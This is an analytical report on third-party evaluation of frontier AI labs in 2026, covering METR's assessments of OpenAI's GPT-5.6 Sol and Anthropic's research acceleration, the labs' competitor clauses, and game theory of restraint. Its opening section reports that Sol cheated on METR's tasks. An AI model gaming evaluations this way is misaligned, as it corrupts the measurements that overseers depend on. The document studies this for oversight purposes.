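Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A horizon of 11 hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, however long the model spends on them.

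Sol cheated in METR's tests, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
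| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how one set of results can give such different answers. Suppose ten tasks each take a person 16 hours, and the model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Suppose b is 1, so the odds of success on each task are h/16.

- If cheating counts as failure, the odds are 3 to 7, and h is 16 × 3/7, or about 7 hours.
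- If METR discards the four attempts, the odds are even, and h is 16 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the odds are 7 to 3, and h is about 37 hours.

If b is 0.5, so that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, the same ten results give about 3, 16 and 87 hours. In the real data, discarding Sol's cheating also left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

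The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. At that rate, the choice of rule can shift the estimate by the equivalent of about 16 months of AI progress.

A critic of OpenAI could cite METR's figure of 11 hours, while an admirer could cite its figure of 270. If Sol could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, its real ability lies somewhere between the two, but that range is too wide to rank it against a rival's model. METR also thinks the harness prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend on the model alone. METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

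METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because Sol's time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a model is far ahead of the field, but it gives readers who distrust OpenAI's scores less independent confirmation than METR's involvement suggests.

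The problem has probably grown since then. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's right to block conclusions

METR had good access to Sol. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its own harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

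METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. It was free to publish anything based only on public information. But METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

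A veto weakens the evidence even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reports the company approved and can't know how many it would have blocked. If METR had found that Sol was dangerous and had needed private evidence to show it, nobody outside the two organisations could be sure that the finding would have appeared. By disclosing the veto, METR at least helps readers judge how much to trust a reassuring result.

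### A sound conclusion with poor support

In May 2026, METR published its review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but didn't think the report adequately supported it.

Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no" in a survey of 20 people, where each answer accounts for five percentage points. METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before that point.

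METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR had run its own evaluations and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field.

A rival would therefore have been right to accuse Anthropic of weak evidence but wrong to accuse it of hiding a dangerous model. The review is useful because METR treated these as separate questions. It also led to changes, since METR had already reviewed an updated draft and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

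Anthropic's argument relied on internal tests and monitoring that it didn't publish. METR saw some of this material in its review but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number mattered because doubling the pace of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim to investors, along with Anthropic's acknowledgement that it had become less certain about the risks.

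METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private report to derive an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

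The figure of 1.97 comes from Brinsa's account and describes a single indicator, not METR's estimate of the whole speed-up. Nobody has measured the speed-up nearly precisely enough to justify the second decimal place. But if the figure is right, Anthropic's public statement was literally true and still misleading. If the estimate was 1.97 and its error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there was a 46% chance that the real figure was at least 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but few readers of "not yet" would have guessed it was close to even.

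In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No rival could have made this criticism with any authority, because only Anthropic and its reviewers had the document containing the evidence. Of all these cases, this one most clearly supports the institutions view that serious disputes need independent access to private evidence.

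But METR was slow to publish the correction, which came 16 weeks after the date of the models it concerned. If progress was running at twice its earlier rate, Anthropic had by then made more than seven months of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it.

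### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a second, larger study on the same day. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they mostly used to analyse data. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

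Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Several different numbers were circulating by then, and people could easily mistake one for another:

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
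|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster Anthropic's staff felt they worked in October | Informal polls on Slack |
| Over 2 times | A researcher's effective output, counting only help from coding agents | Kwa, from public data, in July |
| 1.97 times | One leading indicator in the private August report | METR, according to Brinsa |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | METR |
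| 1.4 times | The same growth, with models from all developers included | METR |
| About 2 times | The pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | METR's overall judgement |

The second row comes from one METR researcher, Kwa (2026), who started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old and applied standard economic models, all of which implied that researchers were getting more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. This shows that outsiders can learn something from public data, but a researcher who gets twice as much done won't necessarily improve the AI models twice as fast.

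METR gave the Slack polls very little weight, for a similar reason. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run. Discounting such evidence is one of the more useful things an evaluator does, because a figure of 12 would have made a good headline for anyone who wanted to sell Anthropic's models or frighten people about them.

The public evidence for METR's own estimate is shaky. The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and most fit the data about as well. METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's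 models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The cause of the speed-up is even less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it AI caused.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR had seen more evidence than these numbers, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, according to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

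Anthropic said it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. Both reasons are believable. A competitor would learn a lot from a list of the obstacles that Anthropic expects to meet next, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly should hesitate to publish details that could speed it up. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is sensitive for either reason, though METR could.

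Anthropic let METR publish its finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The redactions therefore don't look like an attempt to hide bad news about the August report. But rapid progress is partly good news for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, so Anthropic's willingness to let this finding be published is weaker evidence of candour than a willingness to disclose an accident or a failed safeguard would be.

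METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosures, a careful reader who saw the range of 1.1 to 2.9 would have concluded that METR was overconfident, not knowing that the estimate also rested on evidence METR couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish, and accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. METR was more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

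An outside evaluator's conclusion is least likely to satisfy a rival lab. If OpenAI questioned whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, it would want to see the measures and forecasts that Anthropic withheld to keep them from companies like OpenAI. A trusted evaluator can tell a rival its conclusion, but the rival can't check the reasons for it.

Anthropic also controlled part of the agenda. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows this because METR disclosed it.

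### How the terms affect a quarrel between labs

METR's access and its freedom to publish have varied a lot from one piece of work to the next:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | The best internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them | Release of its own private facts, but not the public report |
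| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, its reasoning and a questionnaire | Approval of the whole post |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A veto and a right to redact, neither of which it used |
| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of private facts, which removed most of the key evidence |

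The terms of outside evaluation can change quickly. Anthropic announced better access five days before the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they had agreed to the work before the announcement and expect different terms in future. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in Japan, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

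The pilot is the only one of these projects that covered several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes three terms that would limit the pilot's use in a dispute.

Each company decided which of its private facts METR could publish. Suppose Meta said that Google had exaggerated how closely it monitored its internal models. METR might know the answer from Google's own records, but Google could keep it out of the report. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A fact could settle the dispute between the companies without being highly relevant to those conclusions, so a report that mentioned no redactions could still be missing something important. METR also says that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

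A company could also leave unannounced at any time before it approved the release of its private information, so it is hard to tell why a company is missing from the report. Suppose half the companies METR invites agree to take part, and one in five of those gets a bad result and leaves. Then 50% of all invited companies decline, 10% leave, and one in six of the missing companies left because of a bad result. A rival could hint that any absent company had left for that reason, and the company would find this hard to disprove even if it had just been too busy to take part.

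Silent exit also has a benefit, because without it some companies might have refused to join and METR would have learned nothing from them. xAI wasn't among the four, and it isn't among the partners METR lists for its risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon). METR's work therefore provides little evidence about what xAI does internally.

METR itself chose the third term, under which it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. But the companies usually argue about those comparisons. When two labs each say that the other is more careless, a finding about the whole industry lets both keep saying it. METR's caution is understandable, since a published ranking would give the company in last place a strong reason not to take part again, and METR says it needs good working relationships with the companies. It also left out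 some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

METR could publish the industry-wide report without any company's approval, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot for robust accountability.

### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

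Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack a bank supervisor's authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic dropped a line of inquiry in the middle of METR's assessment. The objection about staff is also strong, since the equivalent of two and a half people had eleven weeks to understand a large company's research.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to the labs, quoting its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants. During the November assessment, a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, which gave this argument some support. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. But METR had also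 told the public in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November that its August report had probably undersold the acceleration. Both statements count against Gyges's argument, because an evaluator that was merely protecting its friends could easily have kept quiet.

Evaluators' need for access is a bigger problem than money. Labs give METR access and tokens, and it took no fee for the assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve. METR relies on Anthropic for the data, the hardware and permission to enter the building, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an evaluator that had several large sponsors and didn't need any one lab's goodwill would still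 need someone's permission to see the evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science can't yet support. Companies don't make structured, standard claims about losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. More independence wouldn't fix this. Even with complete freedom, METR might still have been unable to say whether Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270.

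### Three sets of rules for evaluators

OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the international network of government institutes have each published advice on how outside evaluators should work. They are trying to solve different problems:

| | OpenAI's playbook | Frontier Model Forum | Government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advice | Match the test to the claim | Use outsiders to confirm, challenge or add to a lab's own work | Set the goal first, then design, run and debug automated tests |
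| Comparing two models | Same tasks, scoring and budget, and the same harness or set of harnesses | A lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare | Always the same scoring, though prompts and settings may vary to get each model's best |
| Applied to Sol's time horizon | Decide whether the question is what Sol can do or whether it beats a rival | Rerun the tests, or review whether the method is sound | Mostly out of scope, because Sol was working as an agent |

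OpenAI and the government network both separate tests of what one model can do from comparisons between models. Keeping the two apart would have prevented much of the argument about ARC-AGI-3. For tests of what one model can do, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts to improve a model's performance record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. A rival could then see whether one model had received 40 rounds of prompt changes and another had received two.

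But the network's guide leaves out many of the tests that labs now argue about. It covers existing tests that are graded automatically, and excludes most of the special problems of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It would therefore be more useful in a dispute over a science quiz than in one over Claude Mythos.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, comes closest to addressing selective evidence. It describes reviews in which an outsider checks a lab's whole argument, from the evidence to the safety conclusion, for faults such as "selective use of supportive data while dismissing contradictory findings". It also recommends rerunning tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" was very close to a threshold.

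The Forum's weakness is that developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they may look, so a lab that had selected its evidence could limit the review in the same way. The Forum admits that reviewers who work from documents see how a lab intended its safeguards to work but may miss how they work in practice. It describes what its members do or are considering, and doesn't set a standard they have to meet.

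The rule-makers disagree more about secrecy than about test settings. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which its Canadian counterpart says evaluators should share as much as possible and withhold only sensitive details. The examples are material that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, methods for breaking safeguards, and test questions that would lose their value if they leaked. They don't include information withheld because it might help a competitor. Anthropic would answer that helping other labs speed up is itself a danger, and on that view nearly any fact about successful research would be too dangerous to publish.

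Evaluators can make their results more useful in a dispute without winning that argument. METR reported Sol's results under all three treatments of cheating. If it did the same for every model and included the cheating rate, OpenAI and its rivals could at least argue about the same number without having to reveal how they train their models.

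## Do safety commitments depend on believing a rival's reports?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have clauses about competitors in their safety policies. These clauses differ in what they promise and in how much a lab would have to rely on a rival's reports to apply them.

### Promises with and without a rival in them

The oldest of the three policies is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still used its thresholds to rate Astra in September. Anthropic last revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

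| Policy | Promises that name no rival | Promises that may change with a rival's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical one, "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Risk reports, outside review and other plans it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it is well ahead, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures |
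| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Tests before a new frontier model's first outside release, and release only once an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable | Whether a risk is acceptable may depend on "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" |

Even the promises in the middle column leave the companies some discretion. OpenAI's right to "adjust our requirements" could, on its face, apply to the requirements listed there. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public targets and "not hard commitments", though it meets some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. Google itself decides what risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent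 analysis, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

OpenAI set four conditions for using its clause. It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

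Such clauses are reasonable in that strict filters on one company's model prevent little extra harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model. But they also give the company a reason to describe its rival's safeguards as weak, and its evidence may be selective. Google applies the argument to misuse by outsiders. It doesn't list rivals' safeguards among its factors for releasing a model that speeds up AI research, but it may still settle for security that matches what others apply. It also warns that its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them.

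OpenAI and Google may relax a safeguard if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's clauses give it an extra duty if its rivals are careful. If distrust keeps the labs from learning anything about their rivals, OpenAI's requirements stay as they were, but Anthropic's extra duties never take effect. Anthropic does also promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

### What a lab would have to know

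| Clause | What the lab must establish | Could it find out by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a rival lacks comparable safeguards | How dangerous the released system is, and how well its safeguards work | Partly, by attacking the product |
| Anthropic: it is in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | No, because this depends on unreleased models |
| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all of them can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | No, it needs their reports or an outside review |
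| Anthropic: a competitor has a better safeguard | That the safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | Partly, if the competitor publishes the method |
| Google: other public models pose the same risk | What those models can do and what they refuse | Mostly, by testing them |
| Google: others apply no better security | How well rivals protect their model weights | No |

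Anthropic concedes in its policy that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies. The second clause is especially hard to trigger because it includes the word "all", so one secretive competitor is enough to prevent it.

Exaggerated capability reports could also release Anthropic from a promise to delay a model. Suppose Anthropic is well ahead and is holding a model back until it can show that the risk is contained. A rival then announces, on weak evidence, that it will have an equally capable model within weeks. If Anthropic trusts this claim too readily, it will conclude that it no longer has a significant lead and that its duty to delay has ended, and it may release the model too early. A rival that understated its progress would keep Anthropic waiting longer.

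### A threshold that Anthropic said it had met

A report can trigger a safety commitment. For example, one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is for progress to double in speed, plausibly because of AI.

In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Its position then changed quickly in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

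- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **November 2:** It said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past.
- **November 10:** It said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

In a system card dated the day before the last of these, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

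The determination depends on the policy's wording, which requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Counting expectations makes sense because by the time a new model's scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old, so a company that waited for the scores would add its safeguards late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment covered forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

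Some outsiders had reached the same conclusion first. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed, citing METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Anthropic filed its new determination only four days later, so it is unknown whether such arguments influenced it.

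Several of Anthropic's plans at this threshold require nothing from a rival. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, pursue ambitious security research, and publish the findings subject to outside review.

Anthropic designed the threshold to reflect its definition of a "highly capable" model, the term on which its conditional promises to delay depend. If Anthropic will imminently have such a model and has clear evidence that its competitors won't, it must delay its work as needed until it can make a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that they will too but have contained the risk, it must match their standard. If it has neither kind of evidence, these clauses don't require a delay. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

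### Three yardsticks for faster research

OpenAI's and Google's reports wouldn't give Anthropic a straightforward answer, because each company defines dangerous acceleration differently:

| Company | Pace of AI research that crosses a threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the rate expected without much help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate observed without it |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A generation of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
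| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number |

OpenAI illustrates its Critical threshold with a model generation that takes four weeks, which implies that one normally takes 20. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of pace, which would cut that time to ten weeks. OpenAI could therefore produce a generation every five weeks, twice as fast as Anthropic's threshold, and still truthfully report that it was below its own. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it shows that a rival's accurate report that it has not reached its threshold could mislead Anthropic.

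A claim about productivity would be just as easy to misread. In the simplest model Cotra uses, researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of improvement in algorithms grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. If a rival reports that AI lets its researchers work four times as fast, this model implies that its algorithms improve twice as fast.

In Anthropic's example, the normal yearly gain is ninefold, with computing power and algorithms each contributing a factor of 3. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress raises the gain to only 3 × 9 = 27, while doubling overall progress means a gain of 81. To reach 81 with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27. That is three times their normal pace, and researchers would have to work nine times as fast to achieve it. Cotra thinks the required speedup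 after several months of rapid progress might be about tenfold, because the easiest ideas run out sooner.

Anthropic has admitted to missing an acceleration in its own research, despite having all the data. Its judgement of a competitor's research will be even less reliable.

### Restraint as an assurance game

Game theory helps to show when belief in a rival's report would change what a lab does. In an assurance game, two parties do best if both cooperate, but neither wants to cooperate alone. Suppose two labs each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, and the first lab values the outcomes like this:

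| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab restrains | 4 | 0 |
| First lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint has an average payoff of 4p, and racing has an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

Suppose the lab starts at p = 0.6 and then reads a favourable report about the rival's conduct. A rival that really restrains itself would issue such a report 95% of the time. If a cheating rival would manage it only 30% of the time, the new estimate is

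(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30) = 0.83

If a cheating rival would issue the same report 90% of the time, the result is only 0.61.

| What the lab has read | Chance that the rival restrains | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| A report that 30% of cheaters would issue | 0.83 | 3.30 | 2.83 |
| A report that 90% of cheaters would issue | 0.61 | 2.45 | 2.61 |

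Only the first report changes the lab's decision. With these numbers, a favourable report can persuade the lab only if fewer than about 71% of cheaters would issue it. If 30% of cheaters would have issued one, the absence of a report lowers the lab's estimate of the chance that its rival is showing restraint from 60% to about 10%.

Accusations of selective evidence can change the lab's belief about what cheaters would publish. If the true rate is 30% but the lab believes it is 90% because of the accusations, it races and scores 0.48 points less than it would have with restraint. If the true rate is 90% and the lab still believes it is 30%, it restrains itself and scores 0.16 points less than it would have by racing. With these payoffs, unjustified distrust loses the lab three times as many points as unjustified trust. If restraining alone were worth −2, unjustified trust would lose it more.

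### What the game leaves out

Real labs have more than one rival. If four rivals each have an independent 83% chance of restraining themselves, the chance that all four do is 47%. A lab would have to be about 90% sure of each rival to raise that chance to two thirds. A rival's choice is also rarely all or nothing, since it can pause one training run and continue another.

The labs may instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, the more pessimistic comparison used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). There, a lab does best by racing while its rival holds back. Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 is enough to produce this game. Racing then beats restraint whatever the rival does, so even a perfectly believable report wouldn't help.

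Evidence becomes useful again if the game repeats. Suppose each lab responds to a rival that raced by racing in the next round. A lab that cheats gets 5 and then 2, or 7 in total, while each lab gets 4 in both rounds, or 8 in total, if neither cheats. Cheating therefore leaves a lab worse off over two rounds, as long as its rival detects it in time to respond. Unlike in an assurance game, where a lab needs a convincing report before it acts, here it needs to be able to catch cheating afterwards.

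Anthropic's description of a possible slowdown has elements of both games. Its post *When AI Builds Itself* (June 4, 2026) says that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions would require several labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop together and be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a lab that kept going could take the lead.

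The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names the authors as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute. They wanted checks that would stop a bad actor from using the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". A system card wouldn't provide such a check, since a lab could publish an accurate account of its released models while training a much larger one.

### Have labs loosened promises because of their rivals?

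The clearest case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a rewrite on February 24, 2026 that dropped the company's original promise to pause if adequate protections weren't ready in time. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar doubts about whether one company could slow down without regulation.

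Anthropic's formal explanation was that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic was preparing for what rivals might do, and didn't cite any rival's broken promise or misleading report.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause also covers a possible future release by a rival. Adding the clause gave OpenAI more freedom, but doesn't mean OpenAI has used it. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment, so there should be a public record if it uses the clause.

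These cases show labs loosening commitments because of competitors, but they fit the erosion view poorly because they don't involve disbelief in a rival's reports. An executive who thinks competitors are "blazing ahead" evidently believes they are progressing rapidly. If selective evidence played any part, it may have been in launch pages that made rivals look stronger than they were, and more scepticism about them would have helped.

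Separately, Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have damaged public trust. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Doubt spread from one lab to the rest, as the erosion view predicts, but the cause here was a policy change that Anthropic itself announced.

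### Cooperation between companies that accuse each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Each gave the other API access with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their findings on August 27.

Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude refused up to 70% of the time, which reduced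 its mistakes but also made it less useful.

On August 1, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Both companies still published their test results, though they had finished most of the testing before the dispute began.

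The exchange is good evidence that rivals can work together on safety when the subject is narrow and both can see the benefit. It is weaker evidence of trust, because each company ran its own tests on the other's models and did not have to believe the other's system card. The tests also did not cover unreleased models or security, which Anthropic would need to know about to apply its conditional promises. METR's four-company pilot in early 2026 did cover internal models, but METR did the work rather than the companies.

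Employees have cooperated more openly than their employers. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Three months earlier, Sam Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

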